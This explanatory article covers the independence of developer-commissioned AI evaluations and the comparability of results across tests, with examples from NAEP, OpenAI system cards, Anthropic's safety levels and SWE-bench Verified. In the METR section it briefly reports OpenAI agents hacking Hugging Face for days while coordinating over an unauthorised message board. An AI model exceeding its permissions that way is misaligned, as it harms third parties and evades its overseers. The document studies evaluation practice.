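# Comparability and independence of AI evaluations commissioned by developers

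## What a commissioned evaluation is and who pays for it

An AI evaluation is a structured test of an AI model. Some evaluations measure what a model can do, for instance in hacking or biology. Others test for behaviour that nobody asked for, such as lying, or test whether a developer's safeguards against misuse can be bypassed. The companies that build the most advanced ("frontier") models use the results to decide whether to release a model and with what restrictions, and outsiders have few better sources of evidence about how safe a model is. The same companies carry out most of the tests themselves and are involved in many of the rest.

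OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 involved the usual internal and outside testing. OpenAI ran the model through internal benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. One of them covered safety when a model operates a computer. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* reports that the share of "misaligned" outcomes, roughly those in which the model acted against its developer's intentions, fell from 18.8% with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol to 3.4% with Astra. SecureBio, an outside nonprofit, assessed the model's biology capabilities shortly before its public release, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). Developers often publish such results in a system card, the report that accompanies a new model, although NPR notes that the card may contain little on how the testers reached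 them.

A figure such as 3.4% depends partly on the harness, the software that supplies the model with prompts, tools and memory and limits its time or spending. Testers need a harness because a language model alone only produces text. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests advanced models, described a typical one on an early version of its website. The software repeatedly prompts the model for its next action and lets it run code on a remote server, control a browser and reason "out loud". A prompt explains the tools and sets the task, such as installing the best available open-source language model on the server. If the proposed action is safe and legal, the testers execute it and send the output back to the model.

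Elicitation is the effort testers put into getting a model's best performance, for example by rewording prompts or adding tools. TIME's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI* described METR's researchers as trying to determine whether a model could do something dangerous "if you asked just right". Weak elicitation can make a capable model look harmless, which is one reason it matters who runs the evaluation.

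### First, second and third parties

A commissioned evaluation is one that the developer of the tested model runs, pays for or arranges. The term deliberately includes tests that an outside organisation performs without a fee, if the developer supported them with access to the model or with computing credits (free use of the model).

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which a working group wrote at the request of the state's governor, makes a finer division. First-party evaluators are the developers themselves, second-party evaluators are their contractors, and third-party evaluators are outsiders. The report lists as advantages of third-party evaluators their number (thousands of people are willing to probe a model), their varied backgrounds, and their "lack of commercial and contractual entanglement with AI developers".

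That last condition is demanding if taken literally. The thousands of willing testers can only access models that are already public, and even then the developer has power over them. Bommasani and colleagues point out that companies' terms of service often prohibit safety research, so a researcher who exposes a flaw risks being banned from the platform. Developers have even more power before release, because nobody outside the company can use the model without an invitation.

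*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a mapping study from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), traced every evaluation cited in 75 public system cards to the organisation that performed it and to that organisation's funders. Of the 519 evaluations, 68% were internal, leaving about 166 external ones, or a little over two per card. The same few third-party evaluators appear across developers, and some receive money from the developers whose models they help to evaluate. The funding comes from a small set of philanthropic, corporate and government sources and is more concentrated than would be expected by chance.

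The study states that it covers only what evaluators and funders disclose. Undisclosed payments would make outside evaluation look more independent than it is, while outside tests that a developer leaves out of its card would make it look less common. The 68% is also a share of evaluations, not weighted by effort, so a quick run of a public benchmark may count as much as weeks of expert probing.

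The balance also varies by subject. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* compared 186 developers' release reports with 248 third-party sources on matters such as bias, privacy and environmental impact. The developers' reporting on these matters was sparse, often superficial, and declining in some areas.

### How the line blurs

The most obvious tie between an evaluator and a developer is the fee. In September 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced that evaluators from Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, would work inside the company with access much like an employee's. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that Anthropic pays for this work directly, citing its urgency and the lack of a settled system for funding independent evaluation. Accenture has a separate arrangement with Anthropic to promote Anthropic's AI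 tools to businesses, and NPR found no mention of the possible conflict of interest in either company's press release. NPR still follows common usage in calling the deal a third-party partnership, although Accenture is a second party in the California report's terms.

Evaluators disagree about whether accepting a fee disqualifies them. METR refuses payment for its risk assessments. Apollo Research, another evaluation organisation, argues in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) that evaluators should receive fair compensation, as they would in older and larger industries. This position has some merit because good tests cost money. One evaluator told Axios, for *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), that knowledge of a single serious, unpublished software flaw, which his team would need for a proper hacking test, can cost $50,000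 to $100,000. The opposing worry is that an auditor who publishes an unfavourable report could lose repeat business. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, asked "Is my business going to dry up?" when he described this situation to CNBC from the auditor's perspective.

A developer can also pay for an evaluation to be built and leave others to run it. In 2024, Anthropic offered money to outsiders who would build new evaluations, as The Stack reported in *Anthropic dangles funding for AI model risk and capability evaluation tools*. Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues (2025) point out in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* that the boundary between developing an evaluation and conducting it is sometimes blurred. An outsider may run a test that the developer wrote, or the developer's staff may run one that an outsider wrote with the developer's money, and either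 could plausibly be labeled "external".

Some evaluators also sell other products or services to developers. In February 2025, the US AI Safety Institute chose Scale AI as its first third-party evaluator. FedScoop's *US AI Safety Institute taps Scale AI for model evaluation* describes the company's main business as providing training data for AI. Investment raises a similar difficulty. Vals AI, a for-profit start-up that builds benchmarks, announced a $40 million funding round in August 2026. Readers would want to know whether any developer, or any large investor in a developer, holds shares in such a company.

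Nonprofit evaluators need donors. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how humans could lose control of AI systems, receives money from the foundation Coefficient Giving. The Next Web's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI's rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* reports that the foundation's chief executive expects AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy once Anthropic and OpenAI list on the stock market. If he is right, evaluators that would never charge a developer may come to depend on donations that rise and fall with developers' share prices. This ties evaluators to developers less closely than a fee would, because the donor decides on the grant, but the connection would be hard to find in a system card.

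Evaluators and developers can also have personal ties. The field consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide, according to one estimate quoted by NPR, and Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the British safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that anyone with the necessary expertise has probably crossed paths with the developers' staff. Because of such ties, readers learn little from the label "third party" alone, though the ties don't prove that a result is wrong. Bommasani and colleagues therefore ask for disclosure of whether the developer paid the evaluator and whether it restricted what the evaluator may reveal. The formal conditions of independence cover more than payment.

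### What developers use outsiders for

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members build frontier models, groups outside assessments by the purpose they serve for developers: confirmation, robustness and supplementation.

In a confirmation, the assessor checks the developer's own work and stays within the developer's framework. If a company reports that its model falls just short of a dangerous level of skill at autonomous AI research, an assessor might rerun the tests behind that claim. This requires a nearly identical version of the model, the exact prompts and the scoring rules, and the Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that these conditions are often difficult to meet. An assessor can also review the method without running anything, for example by asking whether a biology test measures the ability to make a weapon or only general microbiology. This kind of review cannot catch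 mistakes that appear only when the test runs. In the broadest form of confirmation, the assessor checks the whole argument, from the results to the conclusion that the model is safe enough to release.

Robustness work uses different methods, which the assessor chooses. It includes adversarial testing, in which outsiders attack the safeguards as a malicious user would. OpenAI says that in its independent lab work, outside teams apply their own methods and reach their own claim about a capability. For GPT-5, it arranged assessments in areas including long-running autonomous work, deception, planning laboratory experiments and offensive hacking, in addition to the tests its internal safety policy required.

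Supplementation means that outsiders provide skills or staff that the developer lacks, which looks very much like contracting. The Frontier Model Forum says this is more about designing a test for a specialised field or adding capacity in a busy period than about evaluating safety claims.

"External testing" in a system card may therefore mean replication, a robustness assessment or supplementation. A successful replication gives the reader grounds to trust the developer's number. A robustness assessment produces a second result from a different test, which may support or undermine the developer's conclusion but cannot be compared directly with the developer's number. The Frontier Model Forum observes that, without technical standards, assessors structure their work differently and their results are difficult to compare. Supplementation adds to what the developer knows, but the reader still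 depends on the developer about as much as before.

### METR as a test of the definition

METR is a good test of these distinctions because it has gone further than most to avoid taking developers' money. TIME reports that Beth Barnes founded it in 2022 after three years as a researcher at OpenAI, partly because she thought a neutral organisation should be developing evaluations. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* describes its first work with Anthropic, OpenAI and others as informal pilots in which the companies gave it some non-public access and computing credits, and says that METR had no formal arrangement with any of them.

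Donations provide most of METR's income. Its listed supporters include the Audacious Project (a funding initiative housed at TED), the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street and the UK government's AI Security Institute. A small part of its income comes from a contract to advise the European AI Office. METR says that it has never accepted funding from AI companies, though it uses "significant free tokens" from them (tokens are the units companies use to measure model usage). It has tightened its policy on donations from these companies' employees. In an earlier forum post, Barnes wrote that METR was open to donations from individual staff members if they were not senior decision-makers and such gifts made up less than half of its funding. It now turns down any donation made by a frontier company's employees or at their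 direction.

Donations to METR have grown quickly. In August 2026 it announced that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, compared with total contributions of $13.6 million in 2024, according to CNBC. The commitments may cover several years, so the two figures are not fully comparable, but METR plainly has enough donors to avoid charging fees.

That same month, METR published its review of a serious incident in which OpenAI's agents (models that act on their own over many steps) spent several days hacking Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The agents used an unauthorised message board to coordinate the attack. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) set out to understand independently how the agents had behaved. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra were METR staff, and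 Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood Research's chief scientist, worked under contract to METR. The three spent a total of six days on OpenAI's premises. CNBC reports that METR said publicly it took no payment from OpenAI for the work.

METR was a third party in the sense that OpenAI paid it no fee, but it was not independent of OpenAI for access, since OpenAI had enlisted the reviewers and they worked in its offices. The review was an investigation after the event rather than an ordinary test, but it fits the broad definition of a commissioned evaluation because OpenAI arranged the work. In a disclosure quoted by NPR, METR says that its work with non-public models and its free computing give it an incentive to maintain "a cordial relationship with AI companies". It also discloses that it shares a research centre with some of those companies' staff and that some people on the project have close personal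 relationships with them.

More donations would only partly reduce METR's dependence on developers. With enough money, METR could pay the list price for its tokens, but it could not buy access to a model that a developer has not released. The dependence is visible in METR's *Featured Research*, which labels 19 of its 22 risk assessments "Partnership" and the other three "No company involvement". Those three all concern DeepSeek and Qwen, Chinese models whose weights (the trained parameters) anyone can download and run without the developer's permission.

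## When two evaluation results can be compared

Readers usually interpret an evaluation result by comparing it with the result for an earlier model, as with the fall in misaligned outcomes from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra. A fall like that is evidence of a better model only if both evaluations used essentially the same test. Easier tasks or more lenient scoring could also lower the figure, even if the model had not changed.

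Comparability is the property of two results that lets a reader treat their difference as a difference between the models. To make this exact, start with the old model's score on the old test and change one thing at a time:

1. Replace the old model with the new one and keep everything else. The resulting change in the score is the model's contribution.
2. Replace the old items (the tasks or questions) with the new ones.
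3. Replace the old conditions, meaning the harness, the elicitation, the time limit and the number of attempts.
4. Replace the old scoring, which includes both the rule for marking an answer and the rule for combining the marks into one number.

Each step contributes some number of points, and chance accounts for the rest:

observed difference = model + items + conditions + scoring + chance

Two results are comparable when items, conditions and scoring contribute nothing to the difference between them, or their contributions are known well enough to subtract, and when the effect of chance is small compared with the difference the reader wants to interpret. The size of each contribution can depend on the order of the steps, because a harder test may lower one model's score more than another's.

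The purpose of a comparison determines how small the unwanted contributions must be. *Comparability Across Different Assessment Systems* (2020), a chapter on school testing, makes the same point. Someone who wants to know which of two models is better at hacking can tolerate an error of a few points if the gap is large. A developer that restricts any model scoring more than ten points above its predecessor needs to know the size of the gap much more precisely.

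Educational testers have worked on how to compare test scores for far longer than AI developers. Moses (2025), in *Scaling, Equating, and Linking*, traces the problem back to Horace Mann's attempt in 1845 to standardise oral school exams, in which pupils had faced different topics and examiners. Moses writes that understanding a reported score requires understanding the test's specifications, testing conditions and scoring procedures. These correspond closely to items, conditions and scoring in an AI evaluation.

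### Validity and reproducibility

A test is valid if it measures what it claims to measure. Two models' scores on the same biology test are comparable because only the model changed, even if the test measures general microbiology rather than the ability to make a weapon. Scores from different tests may not be comparable, even if both tests are valid. For example, if two tests of hacking skill differ in difficulty, a score of 60 on one and 70 on the other is weak evidence of which model is better.

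A result is reproducible if running the same test on the same model gives it again. An outsider might reproduce two published scores exactly and still be unable to compare them, because they came from different tests. Comparability still requires some reproducibility. If a model's score moves by ten points between identical runs, a five-point difference between two models means very little. Cook and Pitoniak's handbook *Educational Measurement*, which contains Moses's chapter, also separates these ideas, covering validity and reliability in one part and the linking of scores in another.

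### How much of a difference is chance

Suppose a model solves 80 of 100 tasks drawn at random from a large pool of similar ones. The standard error is the typical distance between the model's score on such a sample and its score on the whole pool. Here it is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100) = 0.04, or 4 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors in each direction, so the model's score on the whole pool could plausibly be anywhere from 72% to 88%.

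The difference between two scores is more uncertain than either score alone. If two models each score about 80% on separate sets of 100 tasks, each score has a standard error of 4 points, and the standard error of the difference is √(4² + 4²), or about 5.7 points. A gap of less than about 11 points could easily be due to chance. Adding tasks reduces the error slowly. The standard error of a single 80% score falls to 2 points with 400 tasks and to 1 point with 1,600.

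Giving both models the same tasks also helps, because neither can then benefit from an easier set. Suppose the new model solves 10 tasks that the old model failed and fails 5 that the old model solved, raising the score from 80 to 85 out of 100. The standard error of this 5-point gain is about 3.8 points, compared with 5.4 if the models had taken separate sets of tasks. The gain could still be due to chance, but using the same tasks makes the comparison more precise without requiring more of them.

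These calculations assume that the tasks are independent. If the 100 tasks are 20 tasks in five slightly different versions, the true error is larger than calculated. Repeating the test does not remove this error. A model that always gives the same answers will score 80 every time on the same 100 tasks, but its score on the wider pool will remain just as uncertain.

### An average that moves while the model stays the same

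Developers often combine results from several categories into one headline number. Suppose a safety score is the plain mean of four categories, in which a model scores 98, 96, 90 and 70. The headline score is 88.5. The developer could obtain two quite different headline scores from the same answers:

| Categories in the headline score | Category scores | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| All four | 98, 96, 90, 70 | 88.5 |
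| Last category dropped | 98, 96, 90 | 94.7 |
| First two merged into one | 97, 90, 70 | 85.7 |

Dropping the weakest category raises the score by 6.2 points. Merging the two strongest lowers it by 2.8 points, even though every item is still in the test. (The merged category scores 97 if the original two have the same number of items.) The score falls because the merger changes the weights. The two strongest categories' combined share of the headline score falls from half to a third, while the weakest category's share rises from a quarter to a third.

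In the decomposition, dropping a category changes the items, while merging two categories changes the scoring. These changes need different corrections. A developer could avoid the effect of merging by averaging over individual items rather than categories, since each item then has the same weight whatever its category. This would not protect against the removal of a category.

A reader can correct for a dropped category if the developer publishes a score for each category. If the next model scores 94.0 on the three remaining categories, the headline score appears to rise by 5.5 points, from 88.5 to 94.0. But on the three categories that both models were tested on, the score falls from 94.7 to 94.0. This comparison leaves out the dropped category, where the new model might be better or much worse.

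### Bridge runs

The simplest way to keep results comparable would be never to change the test. That rarely works for long in AI, because models soon reach nearly perfect scores on a benchmark and someone replaces it with a harder one. As Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* points out, the scores on the harder benchmark aren't comparable with those on the old one. (Researchers have also tried to link many benchmarks statistically.)

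A bridge run connects the two series of results. The tester either runs the old model on the new test or runs the new model on the old test. Suppose that both bridge runs exist and give these scores:

| | Old test | New test |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 60 | 50 |
| New model | 85 | 72 |
| Gain | 25 | 22 |

Without a bridge run, the reader would see only the old model's 60 on the old test and the new model's 72 on the new test, an apparent gain of 12 points. When both models take the same test, the gain is 25 points on the old test and 22 on the new one, so the 12-point figure understates the improvement by about half. If the new test had been easier than the old one, the apparent gain would have overstated the improvement instead.

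The two like-for-like gains differ because changing the test lowered the old model's score by 10 points and the new model's by 13. The first explanation to check is chance. If each score is based on 100 separate tasks, each gain has a standard error of more than 6 points, so a 3-point difference could easily be due to chance. With many thousands of tasks, the difference would need another explanation.

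Points on the two tests may not be equal units. This is an old problem. Moses recounts that Alfred Binet and Théodore Simon, who published their intelligence test in 1905, conceded that it strictly gave only a ranking but treated it as a measurement for practical purposes. In 1960, Georg Rasch proposed modeling the chance of success on each item from the test-taker's ability and the item's difficulty. In his model, a given improvement in ability multiplies the odds of success by the same factor on every item.

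If the tasks within each test were equally difficult, Rasch's model would make the comparison easy. The new model's odds of success are 3.8 times the old model's on the old test (from 60:40 to 85:15), but only 2.6 times on the new test (from 50:50 to 72:28). Unequal units therefore don't explain the disagreement. If chance doesn't explain it either, the new model has probably improved more at what the old test measures than at what the new test measures.

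School tests provide an example of this disagreement. In 1996, the US National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a regular survey of what American students know, ran two different science tests. In *Issues in Phasing Out Trend NAEP*, Kolen compared the gap between boys and girls on each. He divided each gap by half the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles so that the tests' different scales would not matter. At about age 13, the gap between the median boy and the median girl was 0.34 on one test and 0.13 on the other. Kolen suggested that the first test's greater use of multiple-choice questions might partly explain the difference, though he thought the cause was hard to determine. Two AI models can likewise be far apart on one test of a subject and close together on another.

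When both bridge runs exist, the result in the example should be reported as a gain of 22 to 25 points. If only one run is possible, the reader should know which one it was. A bridge run with the old model also needs conditions that suit that model, since a harness the developer designed around the new model could make the old one look weaker than it is.

Running one model on both tests is like what Moses calls a single-group design, in which the same people take both tests. People may get tired or learn from the first test, so testers sometimes have half the group take the tests in the opposite order. A model that keeps no memory between runs doesn't have this problem. If the old model is no longer available, a tester can instead keep some old items in the new test and compare the models on those items, which educational testers call an anchor. The anchor works only if its items function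 the same way in both tests, and NAEP found in 1986 that it is easy to fail to meet this condition.

### The 1986 reading anomaly

NAEP staff found large drops in the 1986 reading scores of 9- and 17-year-olds compared with 1984, while the scores of 13-year-olds had risen slightly. The drop among 17-year-olds was equivalent to about two years of learning, which was hardly believable after only two years. "This is posing a real mystery here for us," NAEP's executive director, Archie Lapointe, told Rothman (1988), in *Drop in Scores On Reading Test Baffles Experts*.

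The assessment had changed in several ways. *The 1986 NAEP Design* (Messick, 1985) described plans for a new definition of each age group and for one testing period in the spring instead of three across the school year. The 1986 assessment would also cover four subjects, which were reading, science, mathematics and computing. Students still answered reading questions from 1984, but in a different context. NAEP knew such changes could disrupt its trends and, according to Kolen, had tested "bridge samples" of students under conditions similar to those of earlier years, but the conditions were not similar enough to prevent the disruption.

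In the first investigation, *The NAEP 1985-86 Reading Anomaly*, Beaton, Ferris and colleagues (1988) ruled out errors in sampling, scaling and quality control. They documented the changes in the assessment but concluded that the existing data could not show how much each had affected the scores. They had the same problem as a reader who has only the 60 and the 72 in the earlier example. Comparing 1984 students on the 1984 test with 1986 students on the 1986 test cannot separate a change in the students from a change in the test.

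A panel of outside experts nevertheless blamed the test. *NAEP's 'Anomaly' Blamed on Changes In Test's Design* (Rothman, 1988) reported that most members thought the technical changes might have hurt poorer students in particular and so lowered the average. Jeanne Chall, a professor of education at Harvard, argued that the declines were real. Her objection was reasonable at the time, since an implausible result does not prove that the test is faulty.

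NAEP needed a bridge study to separate the two explanations. In 1988, it gave both the 1984 and 1986 versions of the test to a sample of students. Any systematic difference in results between the versions had to come from the test, because the students belonged to the same population in the same year. Investigators could use that difference to correct the 1986 results.

Zwick, Beaton and colleagues published the analysis in *The Effect of Changes in the National Assessment* (1990). According to Rothman's *'Anomaly' in 1986 Reading Results Is Reconfirmed* (1990), they concluded that reading proficiency had declined only slightly between 1984 and 1986 at all three ages and had returned to its 1984 level by 1988. The large drops in the original results were probably due to the changed context of the 1984 questions. For 13-year-olds, the correction turned an apparent improvement into a slight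 decline.

The bridge study did not rule out a small real decline, so Chall may have been partly right, and the investigators never isolated a single cause. They wrote that the results "are not fully understood", and NAEP again declined to publish the 1986 figures as part of its trend. The investigators advised, "When measuring change, do not change the measure." They also recommended that NAEP use new questions to track long-term trends only after those questions had appeared in two consecutive assessments.

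NAEP responded by splitting the assessment into a main assessment, which could change with the school curriculum, and a long-term trend assessment, which kept the same booklets and procedures. This preserved the trend but meant running two programmes whose results could not be compared directly. Even an unchanged question can become easier or harder over time. Kolen describes a science question about acid rain that NAEP used four times between 1978 and 1988. It became easier, presumably because acid rain was in the news rather than because students had learned more science. An AI benchmark can similarly become easier if its questions are included in a model's training data.

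In 2004, NAEP changed the trend assessment itself, partly by offering accommodations that allowed more students to take part. This time it ran the bridge in the same year as the change. About 24,000 students took the modified reading test and about 22,000 took the modified mathematics test. Another 14,000 or so in each subject, about 28,000 in total, took the bridge version, which followed the old procedures.

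## How scope, categories and coverage change

NAEP could plan its 2004 changes years ahead, but AI developers release new models every few months and often revise their evaluations at the same time. Some revisions change the scope, meaning the capabilities and harms a developer sets out to test. Others change the categories in which it reports results, or the coverage, meaning the models, variants, languages and settings it actually tests.

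### Merged and renamed categories

In May 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Instant, a model that does little reasoning before it answers. The *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) includes a safety test built from difficult user conversations. For each of eight categories, OpenAI reports the share of responses that didn't break its content rules.

OpenAI changed two of these categories and announced both changes. It merged "harassment" with "hate" because the two overlapped, and it renamed "violence" as "gore" to separate it from requests for help with violent crime. The second change affected only the name, according to OpenAI, and not the underlying test. The card also shows three earlier Instant models under the new headings. Four of the eight categories are given here, in percent:

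| Category | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.3 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate (now with harassment) | 92.3 | 85.2 | 90.4 | 82.7 |
| Gore (formerly violence) | 84.4 | 76.6 | 86.7 | 70.3 |
| Sexual content | 93.2 | 94.0 | 85.7 | 80.6 |
| Extremism | 100.0 | 98.1 | 100.0 | 94.3 |

A reader can compare the four models with one another in every row. The gore scores can be compared only roughly with the violence scores in older cards, because OpenAI retested the latest versions of the older models and their scores may have moved slightly. The merged hate score has no counterpart in older cards, so if GPT-5.5 Instant had become worse at handling harassment and better at handling hate, a reader couldn't tell from the card. OpenAI gives no overall average for the eight categories, so the merger doesn't change the weights in a headline score.

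The card doesn't give the number of prompts in each category, so it is hard to judge how much of a change is due to chance. The hate score fell by 7.7 points, more than the 5.1-point fall for sexual content, but OpenAI marks only the falls for sexual content and gore as statistically significant.

The size of the extremism prompt set can be estimated from its scores. OpenAI used McNemar's test, which considers only the prompts on which one model passed and the other failed. GPT-5.3 Instant passed every extremism prompt, so these were all prompts that GPT-5.5 Instant failed. Six or more failures would have been significant at the usual 5% level, so there were at most five. If OpenAI scored each prompt once, only a set of 53 prompts fits all the published scores, with GPT-5.5 Instant failing three. In that case, a single answer changes the score by almost two points.

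Under the new headings, the model scored below GPT-5.3 Instant in six of the eight categories, and OpenAI published all the scores. Separate scores for hate and harassment might have looked even worse, but nothing in the card suggests that OpenAI merged the two to avoid that.

### Persuasion leaves the framework

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is its policy for deciding which dangerous capabilities to test for and what safeguards they require. In the beta version, OpenAI tracked four categories of risk: cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. OpenAI dropped persuasion in the second version, *Preparedness Framework* (2025).

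OpenAI now tracks a capability only if the risk from it meets five criteria. There must be a plausible route to harm, and OpenAI must be able to measure the capability. The harm must be severe, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It must be "net new", meaning nobody could have caused it with the tools available in 2021. It must also be immediate or impossible to remedy.

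OpenAI said it removed persuasion because persuasion risks do not fit these criteria and many of them need society-wide solutions. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), it said it would deal with persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. This position is coherent, since propaganda campaigns rarely cause thousands of deaths at once. But OpenAI didn't go through the five criteria one by one, so it is hard to check which of them persuasion fails.

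The timing drew attention because OpenAI's recent models had already risen to "medium" risk in persuasion, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that persuasion had been a strength of the first version and was missing from other companies' frameworks. He also rejected the general approach of defending only against threats that OpenAI can describe in detail.

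The series of persuasion ratings ended, and the other series changed. OpenAI abolished the "low" and "medium" levels, saying they had played no operational part in its work, so a rise from low to medium would no longer change a model's rating in any category. It also split model autonomy into parts, so an old rating for model autonomy has no direct successor. OpenAI kept AI self-improvement as a tracked category and moved two other parts to a new list of "research categories", which it studies but does not have to measure at every release.

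A year later, persuasion returned in a different document. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how its practices align with new laws in California and the European Union. The framework lists "harmful manipulation", including influence operations and election interference, as one of four risk categories, and it is the only one without tiers of increasing capability. OpenAI says that its approach is still exploratory and that monitoring after release may suit these risks better than testing before it. A developer can therefore include a risk in its declared scope without giving readers a score to compare.

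The two documents also set very different thresholds for severe harm. The legal framework covers risks of a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, while the threshold in OpenAI's own framework is thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. That framework's scope may soon change again. Constantin reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) that the company was rewriting it after its Astra model came close to the critical threshold for hacking.

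### Anthropic's safety levels

A developer can also keep a label and change its meaning. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy uses numbered AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. In September 2023, the first version of the policy defined ASL-2 and ASL-3, and Anthropic promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections. The journalist Garrison Lovely (2025), in *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, argued that the company broke this promise when it released the model.

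Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that, since an October 2024 revision, the levels had referred to increasingly strict sets of safety measures. It later added that the current policy did define capability thresholds for ASL-4. Lovely acknowledged this but pointed out that the original promise had also covered "warning sign evaluations", which the new policy did not set out in detail. Anthropic had explained the change in a marked-up PDF linked from its version history page, but not in the page's main text.

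One reader of Lovely's article wondered whether Anthropic had technically broken the promise, since the company had applied the ASL-3 protections as a precaution, without determining that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold that requires them. This defence works only if "reaching" ASL-3 means crossing that threshold, rather than deploying a model with ASL-3 protections, which Anthropic had done.

That ambiguity also makes comparison difficult. In 2023, an AI Safety Level (ASL) described how dangerous a model was, but by 2025 it described the protections around the model. A reader who sees an ASL-2 model followed by an ASL-3 model might assume that Anthropic had measured an increase in capability, when in this case Anthropic had only been unable to rule one out.

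### Variants without their own tests

Coverage can change without any change to the tests. On 5 March 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Thinking and the more expensive GPT-5.4 Pro, but its system card covered only the Thinking version. In *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals* (SOTA means "state of the art"), Parv Mahajan and a co-author (2026) could find no published safety evaluations for GPT-5.4 Pro or for GPT-5.2 Pro, released in December 2025. They had noticed the gap by accident, after spending $6,000 running a biology benchmark on GPT-5.2 Pro instead of GPT-5.2 Thinking. The Pro version did noticeably better on the benchmark than the Thinking version.

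A commenter then pointed out that a Pro version is probably the Thinking model with added software that produces several lines of reasoning and selects the best, rather than a separate model. If OpenAI's tests of the Thinking model allow for attackers who build similar software, a safe result should apply to Pro too. OpenAI's framework does call for such tests, with the most capable settings and the best available software around the model. Mahajan and the co-author corrected their post and added that the practice went back at least to o3-pro, an earlier OpenAI release.

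They kept their main objection, that users and attackers get the whole system and not just the underlying model. OpenAI has sometimes acted on the same view. It tested the Pro version of GPT-5 on biology because the extra computation could raise scores and the underlying model was already near the "High" threshold. A Pro version is worth testing for this reason whenever a few more points could change which safeguards the developer must apply. Outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI decided that testing GPT-5.4 Pro was unnecessary, or tested it and published nothing.

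Because of the missing results, a reader could easily judge the safety of a stronger system by tests of a weaker one. OpenAI's launch announcement gave capability scores for GPT-5.4 Pro, such as 83.3% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, but the safety results were for GPT-5.4 Thinking, the weaker system.

OpenAI tested GPT-5.5 Instant's hacking skills at the highest reasoning effort, even though it deploys the model at a low one, and treated the model as "High" in cybersecurity because of the result. This method is appropriate for finding the worst case, but the score overstates the hacking ability an ordinary user would get.

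OpenAI's 2025 framework covers every frontier model that the company plans to release, but it covers incremental updates and distilled models (smaller models trained to imitate larger ones) only if they show an unexpectedly large increase in capability. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said the company was "quietly reducing its safety commitments" because it no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models, which are models given further training for a particular use. Fortune (2025) reported that he was nevertheless happy overall to see the framework updated. His criticism points to a difficulty in applying the rule, since a developer may need to run at least some tests to discover that an increase was unexpectedly large.

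### The retirement of SWE-bench Verified

Developers sometimes abandon a test because it is faulty. SWE-bench Verified gives a model real software problems and runs test cases on the code it writes. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) ranked SWE-bench Verified seventh in popularity among the benchmarks that developers featured in their 2025 launch announcements. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of the benchmark and said that the benchmark had lost its value as a measure of coding ability (The Decoder, *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*).

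OpenAI audited 138 problems that models often failed to solve, or 27.6% of the benchmark. At least 59.4% of these had flawed test cases that rejected correct solutions. The audit also found that frontier models had seen some of the benchmark's problems in training.

The 59.4% applies only to problems OpenAI chose because models found them hard, and faulty test cases would make a problem look hard. But it still amounts to about 82 faulty problems out of the benchmark's 500, which is enough to distort comparisons between the best models. A model that solved every problem correctly could lose up to 16 points, while one that remembered the expected solutions from training could avoid the loss. A three-point difference between two strong models could therefore easily come from what they saw in training rather than from their skill.

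The faulty test cases are easier to correct than models' exposure to the solutions. If a developer has kept each model's result on every problem, it can drop the problems with faulty test cases and recalculate the old scores. Comparing new models requires new problems, because the developer cannot undo a model's exposure to the solutions.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks benchmarks, shared OpenAI's judgement and rated SWE-bench Verified "Flawed" in September 2026. But developers don't always react to faults as OpenAI did. In July 2025, the research organisation FutureHouse reported that published research contradicted the answers to about 29% of the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very hard academic questions. Baack and colleagues found that more than 60% of the benchmark's mentions in launch announcements that year came after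 the criticism.

### What developers highlight and what they leave out

Baack and colleagues collected every benchmark that 11 leading developers mentioned when announcing 139 model releases in 2025, and found 231. Of these, 63.2% were each mentioned by only one developer, and 38.5% appeared in just one release. Even the most frequently highlighted benchmark, the AIME 2025 mathematics competition, appeared in fewer than half of the announcements.

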